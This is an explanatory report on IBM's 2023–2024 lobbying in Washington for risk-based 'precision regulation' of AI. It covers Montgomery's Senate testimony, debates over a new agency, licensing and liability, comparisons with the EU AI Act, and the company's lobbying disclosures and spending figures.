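# IBM's lobbying for "precision regulation" of AI in Washington, 2023–2024

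## The rules IBM asked Congress to write

IBM is an American technology company that sells artificial intelligence (AI) to other businesses, which use it to manage supply chains, modernize electricity grids and catch financial fraud. In 2023 and 2024 it lobbied the US Congress for what it calls "precision regulation", which would regulate specific uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with stricter rules for riskier uses.

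Congress had taken up AI because of ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in late 2022. On 16 May 2023 a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held the first in a series of hearings on rules for AI. Its chair, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, began by playing a clone of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had composed. Three witnesses testified under oath, according to the official transcript (U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024): Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of current AI systems; and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Altman and Marcus wanted a new federal agency to license powerful models, but Montgomery, with some qualifications, did not.

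Senator Richard Durbin of Illinois said he could not recall large companies coming to the Senate to plead for regulation. Montgomery replied that IBM had been asking for it for years.

### The 2020 proposal

IBM's proposal for precision regulation dates from 21 January 2020, the date on Hagemann and Leclerc's *IBM calls for precision regulation on AI* (2020). Ryan Hagemann in Washington and Jean-Marc Leclerc in Brussels jointly ran the IBM Policy Lab, the company's forum for policy proposals. They published the proposal a day before IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, was due to lead a panel on AI at Davos. BusinessLIVE's *IBM spearheading AI regulation and ethics debate at Davos* (2020) presented it mainly as a call for rules against bias.

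Hagemann and Leclerc's text, which IBM (2023) later circulated as a policy paper, made five recommendations. Companies should name a lead AI ethics official. They should assess each system's potential for harm and keep detailed, auditable records for riskier uses. They should disclose what a system is for, be able to explain decisions with significant consequences for individuals, and test for bias before and after release. A company's obligations would depend on the intended use, the degree of automation and how heavily people relied on the result. The text also split responsibility between "providers" and "owners" of AI systems, roughly the distinction IBM later drew between developers, who build a model or system, and deployers, who use it on customers, employees or the public.

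The 2020 paper called for regulation but proposed little new law. The two wrote that bias testing could happen "without creating new and potentially cumbersome AI-specific regulatory requirements" if companies followed agreed standards. Governments could encourage this by giving firms that certified their compliance some protection from lawsuits, known as a liability safe harbour. Companies would not have to disclose source code or trade secrets.

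Three years later, in *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM*, Montgomery (2023) asked Congress to put much of this into law. She wanted it to "formalize" disclosure requirements and oblige companies to assess high-risk systems. She left out the safe harbours and no longer treated the duty to explain individual decisions as a separate requirement. She also added a demand that developers disclose information about their models and training data, whereas the 2020 paper had proposed only that organizations keep audit trails of such data.

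### Who would have to do what

One of the four parts of the 2023 proposal, "different rules for different risks," is a principle for legislators and does not by itself impose a duty on any company. Montgomery argued that Congress should keep its strictest rules for uses such as supporting decisions on credit, housing or employment, rather than for chatbots that recommend restaurants or draft emails.

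That principle depends on knowing which uses are high-risk, so the second part called for clearly defined risks. Government would have to give guidance on which uses are inherently high-risk, so that developers and deployers could tell in advance which requirements applied to them. Montgomery suggested judging risk by both the size of the possible harm and its likelihood. She did not say who should draw up the list or where the line should fall. When Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana pressed the witnesses for specific reforms in plain English, she told him that "we need to define the highest-risk uses of AI". Her written and spoken testimony does suggest a rough list: credit, housing, employment, law enforcement, elections and misinformation.

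The third part, disclosure, set duties for two groups. Companies would have to tell consumers when they were interacting with AI. Montgomery wrote that consumers should also know "whether they have recourse" to a real person, but in her spoken statement she said "that they have recourse", which reads like a right to reach one. A legislator drafting the bill would have had to ask which she meant. Developers would have to disclose technical information about how they built a model, how it performs and what data they trained it on. She offered IBM's AI Factsheets, which she likened to nutrition labels, as an example to follow. The comparison suggests that developers would disclose a summary of the training data rather than the data itself.

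The fourth part was the impact assessment. For higher-risk uses, companies would have to show how their systems perform on tests for bias, examine other ways the systems could affect the public, and attest that they had done this work. Deployers of certain high-risk systems, such as those used in law enforcement, would also have to keep monitoring and retesting them. Montgomery did not propose a minimum test score, ask companies to submit the results to anyone before release, or repeat the 2020 recommendation that the records be auditable.

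Montgomery also listed internal governance duties alongside the four parts. She said any company developing or using AI should designate a lead AI ethics official responsible for its strategy and set up an ethics board or similar body to guide the work. IBM had done both. Montgomery co-chaired its board, which she credited with a central role in IBM's decision to withdraw its general-purpose facial recognition products. It is less clear whether she wanted the law to compel other companies to do the same. She wrote that companies "must have (or be required to have)" strong internal governance, but left out the words in parentheses when she spoke at the hearing.

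### One model, two products

Suppose, for example, that two customers build on the same foundation model, a large general-purpose model that companies can adapt to many tasks. A restaurant guide makes a chatbot that suggests where to eat, and a staffing firm makes a tool that ranks job applicants.

In both cases, the model's developer must disclose how it built the model, how the model performs, and what went into the training data. The restaurant guide's operator must tell diners that they are chatting with software and whether they can reach a person. It has few other obligations, because no plausible list of high-risk uses would include restaurant recommendations.

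The staffing firm uses the same model, but it would need an impact assessment because employment is one of Montgomery's examples of a consequential use. It would have to test whether the rankings disadvantage groups such as women or older applicants, consider what other harm the tool might do, and attest that it had done both. If the restaurant guide later used its chatbot to screen waiters, it would take on the same duties, even with the model unchanged.

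The case also exposes two gaps. If an employer buys the ranking tool from the staffing firm, both companies are involved in a high-risk use, and Montgomery did not say which of them should run the tests. The 2020 paper had at least called for both providers and owners to make an initial assessment. The second gap is that applicants may not have to be told about the tool, because Montgomery's disclosure rule covers people who are "interacting with an AI system", and someone whose résumé is ranked may never interact with it. The earlier recommendation on explaining decisions would have covered that person. Montgomery mentioned explainability to Kennedy but did not include it among the four parts.

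### The wrench and the joke

Montgomery defended the scheme with an analogy. She wrote that a wrench can help to assemble a desk or build an airplane, but the rules for desks and airplanes depend on use and are "not primarily based on the wrench".

The analogy works well for the staffing firm, which stands between the model and the job applicant much as an aircraft manufacturer stands between the wrench and the passenger. The firm has picked a purpose for the model, can test it for that purpose and can answer for the result.

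Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii raised a case where regulating AI by its use works badly. She told Montgomery that a person can ask an AI tool for a funny joke and ask the same tool for something "like an election fraud kind of a situation", and asked how a rule based on use would distinguish between the two. Hirono was out of time, and the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee transcript contains no reply from Montgomery.

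Precision regulation sorts AI by use, which is difficult with a general chatbot because the company behind it has not settled on a purpose. Users choose the purpose with each request, and a user planning election fraud will not carry out an impact assessment first. If regulators classify the chatbot by its ordinary uses, such as jokes and emails, it counts as low-risk and the rules miss the fraud. If they classify it by the worst thing anyone might do with it, every general chatbot becomes high-risk, and the rules do little to separate risky uses from safe ones.

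In her prepared testimony, Montgomery said the arrival of generative AI had led some people to call for regulating AI "in a vacuum, rather than its application", which she called a serious error. She argued that risk-based rules apply to any application, including unforeseen ones, and hold those who cause harm to account. She cited *A Policymaker's Guide to Foundation Models*, a white paper she had written with Francesca Rossi, IBM's global leader for AI ethics, and Joshua New of the Policy Lab. In their own summary, published by IBM as *What policymakers need to know about foundation models*, the three conceded that these models can create new risks and amplify old ones, and gave the example of hallucination, the generation of false but plausible content. They still wanted policy to stay "appropriately focused on the deployers of AI systems". They asked policymakers to promote transparency,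 use flexible approaches, distinguish between kinds of business model and study emerging risks carefully.

This addresses some of Hirono's worry. Election fraud is illegal whatever tool the fraudster uses, and a company that runs a public chatbot is a deployer. Later in the hearing, Montgomery told Senator Peter Welch of Vermont that companies should be held accountable now for deploying AI that spreads election misinformation. In a German-language position paper, IBM listed damage to the integrity of elections among the possible far-reaching consequences of AI applications and called for stricter regulation of high-risk ones. But this kind of accountability mostly comes after the harm, and it leaves open what a chatbot's operator should do beforehand about a tool that can write both jokes and fraudulent messages.

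IBM's own reasoning also does not support a general focus on deployers. In *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*, her written answers to senators dated 5 June 2023, Montgomery (2023) said rules should fall on the entities "best equipped to remediate problems". For a biased hiring process, that may well be the deployer. For a model that invents facts or helps with fraud on request, it will often be the developer, who trained the model and can retrain it. Altman had just told Hirono that GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, refuses requests for violent content and for content that encourages self-harm. A small business renting such a model cannot easily build those refusals into it. On IBM's principle, then, at least some duties belong with developers.

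IBM's slogan about "not regulating the technology itself" does not quite describe its proposal, which included a duty to disclose training data and model performance. That duty attached to the model, whatever anyone later built with it, and was the only part of IBM's plan that applied to every developer's models. Testifying under oath, Montgomery put it first when Kennedy asked what she would do if she were queen for a day. But she left it out of her spoken opening statement, and the seven-point version of the proposal in her June answers listed only "disclosure requirements for consumer-facing uses of AI". Even in its fullest version, the duty only required developers to publish information and did not limit what they could build or release.

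### The European comparison

Senator Chris Coons of Delaware asked Montgomery whether the European Union was heading in the right direction with its AI Act, then a draft. She answered that the Act's conception was "very consistent with this concept of precision regulation", because it regulated the use of the technology in context. The Act also banned some uses outright, as she reminded Kennedy.

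This was a fair description of the European Commission's original draft. In its comments on that draft, IBM (2021) had praised the risk-based approach and said that it had long wanted to regulate "high-risk use cases, not the AI technology itself". Montgomery later used nearly the same wording before the Senate.

By the day of the hearing, though, the European text was moving away from it. Five days earlier, two committees of the European Parliament had agreed on a version with new obligations for foundation models, as Drake, Peets and Topol reported in *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023). According to a document from the Council of the European Union, where the EU's member states negotiate, those states planned to regulate general-purpose systems that might end up in high-risk uses, from conception onwards. Both institutions, according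 to the same document, wanted to divide responsibility more fairly among the companies along the AI supply chain. European legislators had faced a version of Hirono's problem and responded by proposing duties on the model as well as on its uses.

In November 2023, a group of trade associations objected in BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* that the proposed rules for general-purpose AI were inconsistent with a technology-neutral, risk-based law. The argument closely resembles IBM's. BSA, a software trade association, lists IBM as a member, and Leclerc chaired BSA's policy committee for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, according to the author note in the precision regulation paper. But the statement came from the associations, so it is weak evidence of what IBM itself thought of the new duties.

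When the European Parliament adopted the EU AI Act on 13 March 2024, IBM's *Media Alert* (2024) applauded the vote and praised the risk-based approach. The final Act kept special requirements for general-purpose models on top of its other rules, as RAND's *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* explains. The European's *Roadmap to AI compliance now a top priority*, an article presenting IBM's view, noted that high-impact models such as GPT-4 would have to undergo additional evaluations, and called the approach and framework "appropriate".

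Part of the EU law IBM was welcoming resembled its own request to Congress. Since 2 August 2025, TechRepublic reported, providers of general-purpose models in the EU have had to maintain technical documentation and summaries of their training data, which is close to the disclosure Montgomery had asked Congress to require. The additional evaluations apply because of what a model might do, before anyone has chosen a use for it, and nothing in the four parts of IBM's proposal corresponds to them. IBM could call such a law appropriate in Brussels without having proposed anything like it in Washington. Its emphasis in Washington later shifted toward lighter regulation. In a March 2025 submission on the new administration's AI plans, which Montgomery signed, IBM (2025) supported a "permissive regulatory regime".

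## Who would enforce the rules: existing agencies, a new agency or the courts

A company could ignore a duty to test for bias if nobody had the power to check. In her spoken opening statement, Montgomery asked Congress for rules but did not say who should enforce them. Senators raised the question throughout the hearing, and she did not give a simple yes or no.

### What Montgomery told the senators

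Durbin was the first to raise the subject, asking Marcus which existing agency could deal with AI. Marcus said many could help, including the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. But he thought the country probably needed a Cabinet-level organization, because AI posed so many risks and required so much technical expertise and coordination.

Senator Lindsey Graham of South Carolina then asked all three witnesses about a new agency. He said nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and he wanted a similar agency for AI. Altman and Marcus agreed. Montgomery said she "would have some nuances" and wanted to build on what was already in place. When Graham objected, she granted that "we don't have an agency that regulates the technology". Graham asked whether there should be one. She said "I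 don't think so" and began to explain, but he cut her off and concluded that IBM "says we don't need an agency". His question came right after her remark about regulating the technology, though, so she may have been rejecting only an agency that would do that.

Graham next asked whether a company should need a licence to produce one of these tools. "Some of them, potentially, yes," Montgomery answered, according to the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, before returning to the need to define risks. That suggests she was thinking of licences for dangerous uses, although Graham had asked about producing the tools and she did not correct him.

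When Coons asked about the European approach, Montgomery returned, unprompted, to the question of a new agency. She said she did not want to "slow down regulation to address real risks right now" and that existing regulators had been clear that they could act in their own fields. Coons replied that those regulators were short of resources and lacked many of the legal powers they needed, and Montgomery agreed. When she called for continuous governance of AI models, Kennedy asked, "Governance by whom?" She spoke of technology governance and organizational governance but did not name a regulator.

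Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey, who described himself as "the child of two IBM parents", pointed out that several federal agencies regulate cars. He asked IBM's Christina Montgomery whether she could imagine the need for a nimble, specialized agency for AI, and she said, "Oh, absolutely." He then asked whether she would encourage Congress to work out the right agency, in addition to using the powers it had. She reframed the question, saying she would encourage Congress to make sure it had the skills and resources to regulate uses of AI and understand new risks, and ended with "So, yes."

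Welch, who spoke next, still reasonably counted only two of the three witnesses in favour of an agency. Taken together, though, Montgomery's answers suggest she thought that regulators should start now with the powers they have and that a specialized agency might come later if it regulated uses of AI, although she never said so directly.

### The case for existing regulators

Montgomery never got to set out her reasons in one place, but her answers indicate that she thought AI does its harm in fields that regulators already cover, that those regulators can act, and that waiting for a new agency would delay action.

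Precision regulation offers a reason to rely on existing agencies. Montgomery told Durbin that government should regulate AI "at the point of risk", where technology meets society, and a regulator that already knows hiring or lending is well placed to do that. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, for example, enforces the federal laws against job discrimination that a biased tool for ranking job applicants might violate. Marcus objected that AI creates too many risks for each agency to handle its own share without coordination. Montgomery partly supported him when she told Coons that many of the issues "span multiple domains, elections and the like". Coons interrupted before she could say what followed from that, but such overlap is usually a reason to put one body in charge.

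IBM's proposed rule that developers disclose training data and performance would also lack an obvious enforcer. A bank regulator can ask a bank for its impact assessment, but the disclosure rule applies before anyone has chosen the field in which a model will be used. The FTC might treat a false disclosure as deception, but it would need staff who understand how developers train large models. Montgomery had conceded that no agency regulates the technology.

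Marcus gave an example of a product that existing regulators could miss. Weeks after OpenAI released plugins for ChatGPT, someone built Auto-GPT, open-source software that gave AI systems access to the internet and to source code. Marcus wanted an outside agency to check the cybersecurity of such a tool before its release. Auto-GPT belonged to no particular industry, so no industry's regulator would have had much reason to look at it beforehand. The case for relying on existing regulators is weakest for products like this, for the same reason that it is hard to regulate general chatbots by use.

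Montgomery had some evidence that existing legal powers could be applied to AI. BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported on the day of the hearing that the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, had pledged to use existing law against abuses that AI makes possible. But after Montgomery's concession to Coons, building on existing agencies has to mean giving them more money and authority. She partly addressed this in her written answers of 5 June, where she asked for "mechanisms for identifying gaps", meaning areas where AI might directly harm consumers and existing authorities could not remedy the harm. She did not say who would look for the gaps, or whether a new agency might fill one.

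At the subcommittee's third hearing on AI, in September, Blumenthal disputed the argument that existing laws are enough. The country has laws on airline and drug safety, he said in the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, yet nobody would argue that it can therefore do without specific protections for medical devices or cars. This only partly answers IBM, which wanted new rules but proposed to leave them to existing enforcers. In May, Blumenthal had also made a point that supports IBM's position. He told the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies, but without money and scientific expertise "you guys will run circles around them". A shortage of experts would hamper a new agency as well as the old ones, though a single agency could at least pool the few that government manages to hire.

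Speed is not an argument against a new agency in the long run, because Congress could use existing powers while it designed one, as Booker had proposed. Welch wanted a commission, like those Congress had created for the railroads and Wall Street, because he thought Congress could never keep up with technology. IBM's rules would also have to wait for Congress, since a regulator generally cannot demand an impact assessment that no law requires.

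Graham also wanted an agency that could put a company out of business by taking away its licence, which few existing regulators could do. He thought the threat would give developers an incentive to build their tools properly. A sector regulator can punish a bank for using a discriminatory lending tool, but it has no comparable power over the company that trained the underlying model.

### Regulatory capture

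An agency can also fail by coming to serve the companies it oversees, a problem known as regulatory capture. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate" and that this had been the country's history for a hundred years.

Hawley based his objection on the record of existing agencies, which IBM wanted to rely on, so it applies to IBM's plan as much as to Graham's. A defender of IBM could reply that AI companies would find it harder to capture a dozen regulators than one, though Montgomery did not make that argument at the hearing. But regulators with only a few AI specialists each might depend on the companies for expertise.

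Marcus, who wanted an agency, named capture as one of its dangers, but he described a different process, in which rules are so burdensome that only big companies can comply. Government then appears to be acting, small competitors stay out, and little else changes. IBM made more use of this version. In September, Montgomery said that a handful of the most powerful companies should not write the rules, according to the Tyler Morning Telegraph's *IBM exec explains the difference between it and prominent AI competitors*. Marcus's version gave IBM an argument against licences in particular, because a licence is expensive and the largest developers can best afford one.

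### IBM rules out licences

Licensing became a concrete proposal on 8 September 2023, when Blumenthal and Hawley announced a framework for an AI law. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill ready by the end of the year.

The two senators wanted an independent oversight body to run a licensing regime. Companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition, would have to register and seek a licence, according to the law firm Crowell's summary, *Oversight of AI*. The body could audit applicants. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) gave GPT-4 as an example of a model that would need a licence, and reported that companies would have to test for harm before deployment and disclose failures after launch.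 The senators also wanted private parties to be able to sue, in addition to the body's own enforcement, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observed that government would need to settle some definitions before it could license developers properly. IBM's list of high-risk uses also depended on definitions that had yet to be settled.

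The framework would have licensed both powerful models and risky applications, so it did not follow IBM's distinction between regulating a technology and regulating its use. A company could accept one type of licensing without the other. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the September hearing that AI services in high-risk sectors could face enhanced licensing and certification where necessary. Montgomery's "some of them, potentially, yes" is compatible with that position. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, went further at the same hearing, supporting both licences for advanced models and an independent agency.

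IBM moved in the opposite direction. That month its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, urged Congress and the administration in a statement to regulate AI, but wrote, "We should not create a licensing regime for AI." He made no exception for high-risk uses. He argued that licences would raise costs, put smaller companies and open-source developers at a disadvantage, and "cement the market power of a few players". Four months earlier, IBM had given licensing qualified support.

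The statement became IBM's standard text on the subject. Montgomery (2023), in *Why AI?*, referred readers to Krishna's piece for a description of effective regulation. Inquirer Business reprinted it that October as *How governments and companies should advance trusted AI*, and Daily Tribune (2025) reported that an IBM official had repeated its three tenets, including the one against licences.

Krishna supported his case by comparing AI to semiconductors. "We have never licensed the invention of new chips," he wrote, adding that government regulates when, where and how people use them. This is a fair reply to Blumenthal and Hawley, who, according to WIRED, would have restricted work on models like GPT-4 to licensed companies. It does not answer Marcus, who thought research should continue but wanted a safety review before companies released a product to 100 million people. A chip also does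 little until someone builds it into a product, whereas a developer can release a new model directly to the public.

Krishna's statement hardened IBM's position on licences but did not mention a new agency. IBM's clearest answer on enforcement was still Montgomery's from June, when she asked for "relevant regulatory agencies with technical expertise" without naming any. Her phrase suggests existing bodies but does not exclude a new one.

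President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI at the end of October. In *IBM CEO Welcomes US Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, Krishna welcomed the order's focus on how the government itself buys and uses AI, and said open innovation was the best way to address concerns about safety. Openness may help outsiders find a model's faults, but it doesn't give anyone the power to make a developer fix them. In a May 2026 interview, Krishna did not object to security reviews of AI but wanted them to take days or weeks, and he warned against "bloated bureaucracy", according to Fox Business' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground*.

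### Reasonable care and the right to sue

Hawley distrusted agencies, so he favored enforcement through the courts. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked the witnesses in May. He proposed a federal private right of action, which lets individuals sue over violations of a law instead of waiting for a regulator to act. Marcus thought this would be too slow, since litigation can take a decade or more. Hawley answered that the threat of a lawsuit was itself powerful, and asked how IBM would like someone to sue it for $100 billion.

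Blumenthal then interjected that Montgomery had suggested a duty of care, which he thought "fits the idea of a private right of action". Montgomery replied, "Yes, that's exactly right."

Her earlier suggestion was narrower. She had told Graham that IBM wanted to "condition liability on a reasonable care standard", and she soon tied the standard to Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. If Congress made that shield depend on reasonable care, a careless platform would lose a defence. People it harmed would still need an existing ground for suing, such as negligence, whereas a private right of action would give them a new one.

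She also seemed to be referring to existing law when she went on to say that AI "is not a shield" and that a company that discriminates in lending or hiring is responsible for that today, whether it relied on a tool or a human. She may have taken Blumenthal's remark as a general call to hold companies responsible. But he made it while Hawley was arguing for a new federal right, and the senators could fairly conclude that she had accepted such a right under oath.

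Twenty days later, Montgomery wrote that she wanted agencies to enforce the rules "rather than through a private right of action". Durbin had also asked whether she agreed with Altman that AI needed a new liability framework. She did not think so. She said there might be "discrete situations" in which AI caused a new kind of harm, but for the most part she trusted the common law, the body of rules courts have built case by case. She opposed extending Section 230 to AI, and suggested that a national privacy law could include accountability mechanisms for AI systems that make consequential decisions about people.

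Suppose the staffing firm never carried out its impact assessment, and its tool ranked a job applicant low. If the law included a private right of action, she could sue over the missing assessment. Under the approach in IBM's written answers, only an agency could pursue that violation. She could still sue for discrimination under existing law, but without the test results that might have helped her prove it.

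Krishna sounded bolder that autumn, when he argued in an interview for Politico's *IBM CEO* that making companies legally liable for their products "tends to create a lot more accountability". He wanted developers to answer for flaws that cause harm and deployers to answer for misuse. He acknowledged that this would expose IBM to legal risk, but said the risk was limited, partly because IBM mainly builds models for other companies, which have a financial interest in obeying the law. He was therefore recommending a rule that he expected to weigh less on IBM than on companies with public chatbots.

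Krishna and Montgomery agreed on immunity. In his September statement, Krishna warned against another broad shield from liability "irrespective of reasonable care". His example, nearly the same as hers, was an employer who cannot escape a discrimination charge by using AI. Neither point would require a new law. Krishna's call for liability in court is consistent with IBM's opposition to a private right of action if he meant claims that people can already bring.

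Krishna's remarks on developers are harder to reconcile with the June answers. He wrote that a developer whose financial algorithm promotes fraud should be liable for the harm, and that legislation should hold creators and deployers accountable according to their roles. He also told Politico that IBM was encouraging Congress to think about "the rules for accountability". Montgomery had written that the common law was enough, which would leave Congress few such rules to write. NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, also considered the question unsettled, and its *Liability Rules and Standards* left it to "courts, agencies, and legislatures over time". Krishna said "we can debate how do you make people accountable", but he did not explain how lawmakers should enforce the accountability he wanted.

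In the June answers, Montgomery also asked for federal preemption, under which a federal law overrides state laws on similar concerns. Most of the common law on negligence is state law, so a broadly worded preemption clause could block some of the lawsuits that IBM was counting on to hold companies to account.

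## What IBM's lobbying disclosures show

IBM also lobbied legislators and officials in private, through lobbyists it employs. The Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) of 1995 requires the company to file public reports on their work every quarter. These reports show that IBM lobbied on AI in both 2023 and 2024, but not how much it spent on that lobbying or what it asked for.

### How an LD-2 report works

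On the quarterly form, the LD-2, lobbying firms report their income from a client, while organizations with their own lobbyists, such as IBM, report their expenses. Both give a single estimate for the whole quarter, rounded to the nearest $10,000. Small sums can go unreported. ProPublica, a news organization that keeps a database of the filings, puts the threshold at $3,000 a quarter for firms and $13,000 for organizations with in-house lobbyists.

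The filer then sorts its lobbying into broad areas such as tax, trade and defense. For each area, it lists the specific issues and bills, the parts of government it lobbied, and the lobbyists involved. The form has no line for the amount spent on each issue or the position the filer took.

IBM's *Lobbying Report* (2024), which covers one quarter of 2023, lists lobbying in eight areas, including labor, taxes and civil rights. It puts AI under technology policy, alongside blockchain, 5G and weather modeling. The AI entries include "AI regulatory governance", foundation models and AI bias, but they don't show whether IBM supported or opposed AI rules in Congress.

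For technology policy as a whole, IBM listed both houses of Congress and 14 executive bodies, including the White House, the Army and the Federal Reserve. The form does not show which of them IBM talked to about AI.

Eleven people lobbied for IBM on technology policy that quarter, including Hagemann, who co-wrote the 2020 proposal, and New, who co-wrote the white paper on foundation models with Montgomery. The two probably lobbied for the ideas they had published. Montgomery is not on the list. The LDA does not treat testimony to a congressional committee as a lobbying contact, so IBM did not have to report her testimony, its most visible intervention on AI.

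### What IBM spent

The dollar totals are probably accurate for what they cover. The GAO, Congress's audit office, estimated in *Observations on Compliance with Requirements* that 97 percent of the lobbyists who filed reports between mid-2022 and mid-2023 could document their income and expenses.

John Chevedden, an IBM stockholder who wants the company to disclose more, added up its federal lobbying spending in two letters to other investors. His 2024 letter, *Stockholder Alert*, gave $72.668 million for 2010 to 2023, including $11.56 million for 2022 and 2023. *Notice of Exempt Solicitation Pursuant to Rule 14a-103* (Chevedden, 2025) gave $78.198 million for 2010 to 2024, including $22.24 million for 2021 to 2024. The difference between the two long-run totals is IBM's 2024 spending, $5.53 million, which leaves $5.15 million for 2021. The table adds three quarterly totals from *Lobbying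 Update* and later notices by Quiver Quantitative, a company that republishes lobbying data for investors.

| Period | IBM's federal lobbying, all subjects | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $5.15 million | remainder of the four-year sum |
| 2022 and 2023 together | $11.56 million | investor's sum |
| 2024 | $5.53 million | difference between the two letters |
| Last quarter of 2024 | $1.10 million | quarterly filing, as republished |
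| First quarter of 2025 | $1.04 million | quarterly filing, as republished |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $1.22 million | quarterly filing, as republished |

The 2024 figure is uncertain. IBM signed its report for one quarter of 2023 on 26 June 2024, long after the quarter ended, so it was probably correcting an earlier version. If the correction changed the total, the 2024 estimate is off by the same amount.

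IBM's lobbying spending changed little as Congress took up AI. The company spent about 7 percent more in 2024 than in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, and slightly less than its average for 2022 and 2023. IBM may have shifted existing lobbyists from other subjects to AI, or it may already have been lobbying on AI just as much.

The issues IBM listed did not track its lobbying spending. It spent $1.1 million in the last quarter of 2024, compared with $4.43 million over the first three quarters, or nearly $1.5 million each. Yet in that last quarter it named half a dozen bills concerning AI, while the 2023 report had named none. Spending stayed close to the lower level in 2025, at $1.04 million in the first quarter and $1.22 million in the second, according to Quiver Quantitative.

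### The outside firms

IBM also hires lobbying firms, which file their own reports. Adding their fees to IBM's total would probably count the same money twice. On its website, IBM describes the amounts in its federal reports as its "total lobbying expenditures", which suggests that they already include these fees.

Kamins Consulting's fees don't show how much of its work for IBM concerned AI. The firm reported $50,000 from IBM in every quarter of 2023, or $200,000 for the year, according to ProPublica. It reported the same quarterly amount in the third quarter of 2019, when its list of lobbying subjects already included AI, blockchain and quantum computing. The matching amounts suggest a flat retainer that doesn't vary with the amount of AI work, rather than new spending in the rush to lobby on AI after ChatGPT.

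In the last quarter of 2023, Kamins began listing the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (S. 3312), which senators had introduced that November. The firm oddly entered it under trade, after US-China policy, and its fee did not change. Kamins had stopped listing Section 230 reform at the start of 2023, a few months before Montgomery discussed that law with senators, so one firm's list is a poor guide to IBM's whole agenda.

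IBM hired a larger lobbying firm in 2024. Mehlman Consulting's *Lobbying Registration* (2024), effective from 1 July, listed AI as a subject along with tax competitiveness, semiconductors, and trade and investment. The firm listed 17 lobbyists for the account, all of them former officials or congressional staff. Bruce Mehlman, the first on the list, had been assistant secretary of commerce for technology policy. Registrations do not include fees, and they can list subjects a firm only expects to work on. Another firm registered with the U.S. Senate that October to lobby for IBM only on corporate and international tax.

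### Two bills on IBM's list

Of the AI bills that IBM named in late 2024, S. 3312, the *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (U.S. Congress, 2024), came closest to IBM's own proposal. It sorted AI systems largely by what companies use them for. Republican John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar led the bill's sponsors.

As introduced, the bill had two main tiers. The first covered "high-impact" systems, which were used in decisions about people's access to things like housing, employment, credit and health care. Companies deploying these systems would have had to send transparency reports to the Commerce Department. The second, stricter tier covered "critical-impact" systems, which included some uses in biometric identification, critical infrastructure and criminal justice. Companies deploying these would have had to assess the risks and certify that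 they met the department's standards. Large internet platforms would also have had to tell users when generative AI had produced the content they were seeing.

Much of this resembles what Montgomery had asked for six months earlier. The rules would have been stricter for riskier uses, companies would have tested and certified their own systems, and developers would not have needed a licence. An existing department, Commerce, would have enforced the law, but it lacks the specialist knowledge of hiring or lending that was the main advantage of relying on existing regulators.

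S. 3312 also differed from Montgomery's proposals. It would have required reports to the government, which she had not asked for, but its main duties fell on deployers of the riskier systems, whereas her disclosure rule covered all developers. A committee approved an amended version in July 2024 and sent it to the full Senate that December, according to Bill Sponsor's *Artificial Intelligence Research Innovation and Accountability Act of 2023*. The bill went no further before that Congress ended.

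The PREPARED for AI Act (S. 4495) would have required federal agencies to assess and classify the risks of an AI system before buying or using it, and to write safeguards into their contracts with suppliers. Matching safeguards to risk fits precision regulation well, but the bill would not have applied to a private employer's hiring tool or a bank's lending model. IBM sells technology to federal agencies, so it also had a commercial interest in the terms on which they buy AI.

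It is unclear whether IBM publicly endorsed either bill. Companies list a bill the same way in lobbying disclosures whether they want Congress to pass, amend or drop it. S. 3312 resembles IBM's proposal, so IBM plausibly supported it, but the company might equally have been lobbying to remove the reports to Commerce.

Most of the other AI items in that quarter's filing had little to do with regulating risky uses. The list, as reproduced by Quiver Quantitative, included the CREATE AI Act, which would have established a shared national computing resource for AI researchers, and funding for the US AI Safety Institute. So even if IBM had published what it spent on AI lobbying, that figure would have overstated what it spent lobbying for precision regulation.

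### Comparing IBM with other companies

OpenAI spent $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $800,000 in the first half of 2024, according to *AI Lobby Expands*, citing data from OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics. Anthropic's lobbying also grew. IBM averaged about $2.8 million per half-year in 2024, more than three times what OpenAI spent in the first half.

The filings don't show whether IBM or OpenAI spent more on AI lobbying. IBM's larger total also paid for work on foreign tax credits, visas for skilled workers and apprenticeships. Assuming that OpenAI, whose business is AI, lobbied only on AI, it would have outspent IBM on the subject if AI made up less than about 29 percent of IBM's spending.

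For the largest technology companies, the totals are even less useful as a measure of AI lobbying. Meta, Google and Microsoft also lobby for large businesses outside AI, from advertising to cloud computing. LegiStorm, a database on Congress and lobbying, listed Meta among the biggest lobbying clients of early 2024, just after the drug industry's main trade association, which spent $9.6 million in one quarter. Companies also count different things as lobbying, because the LD-2 lets them use either the LDA's definition or one of two definitions from the tax code. ProPublica warns that some filers include money spent on lobbying state governments.

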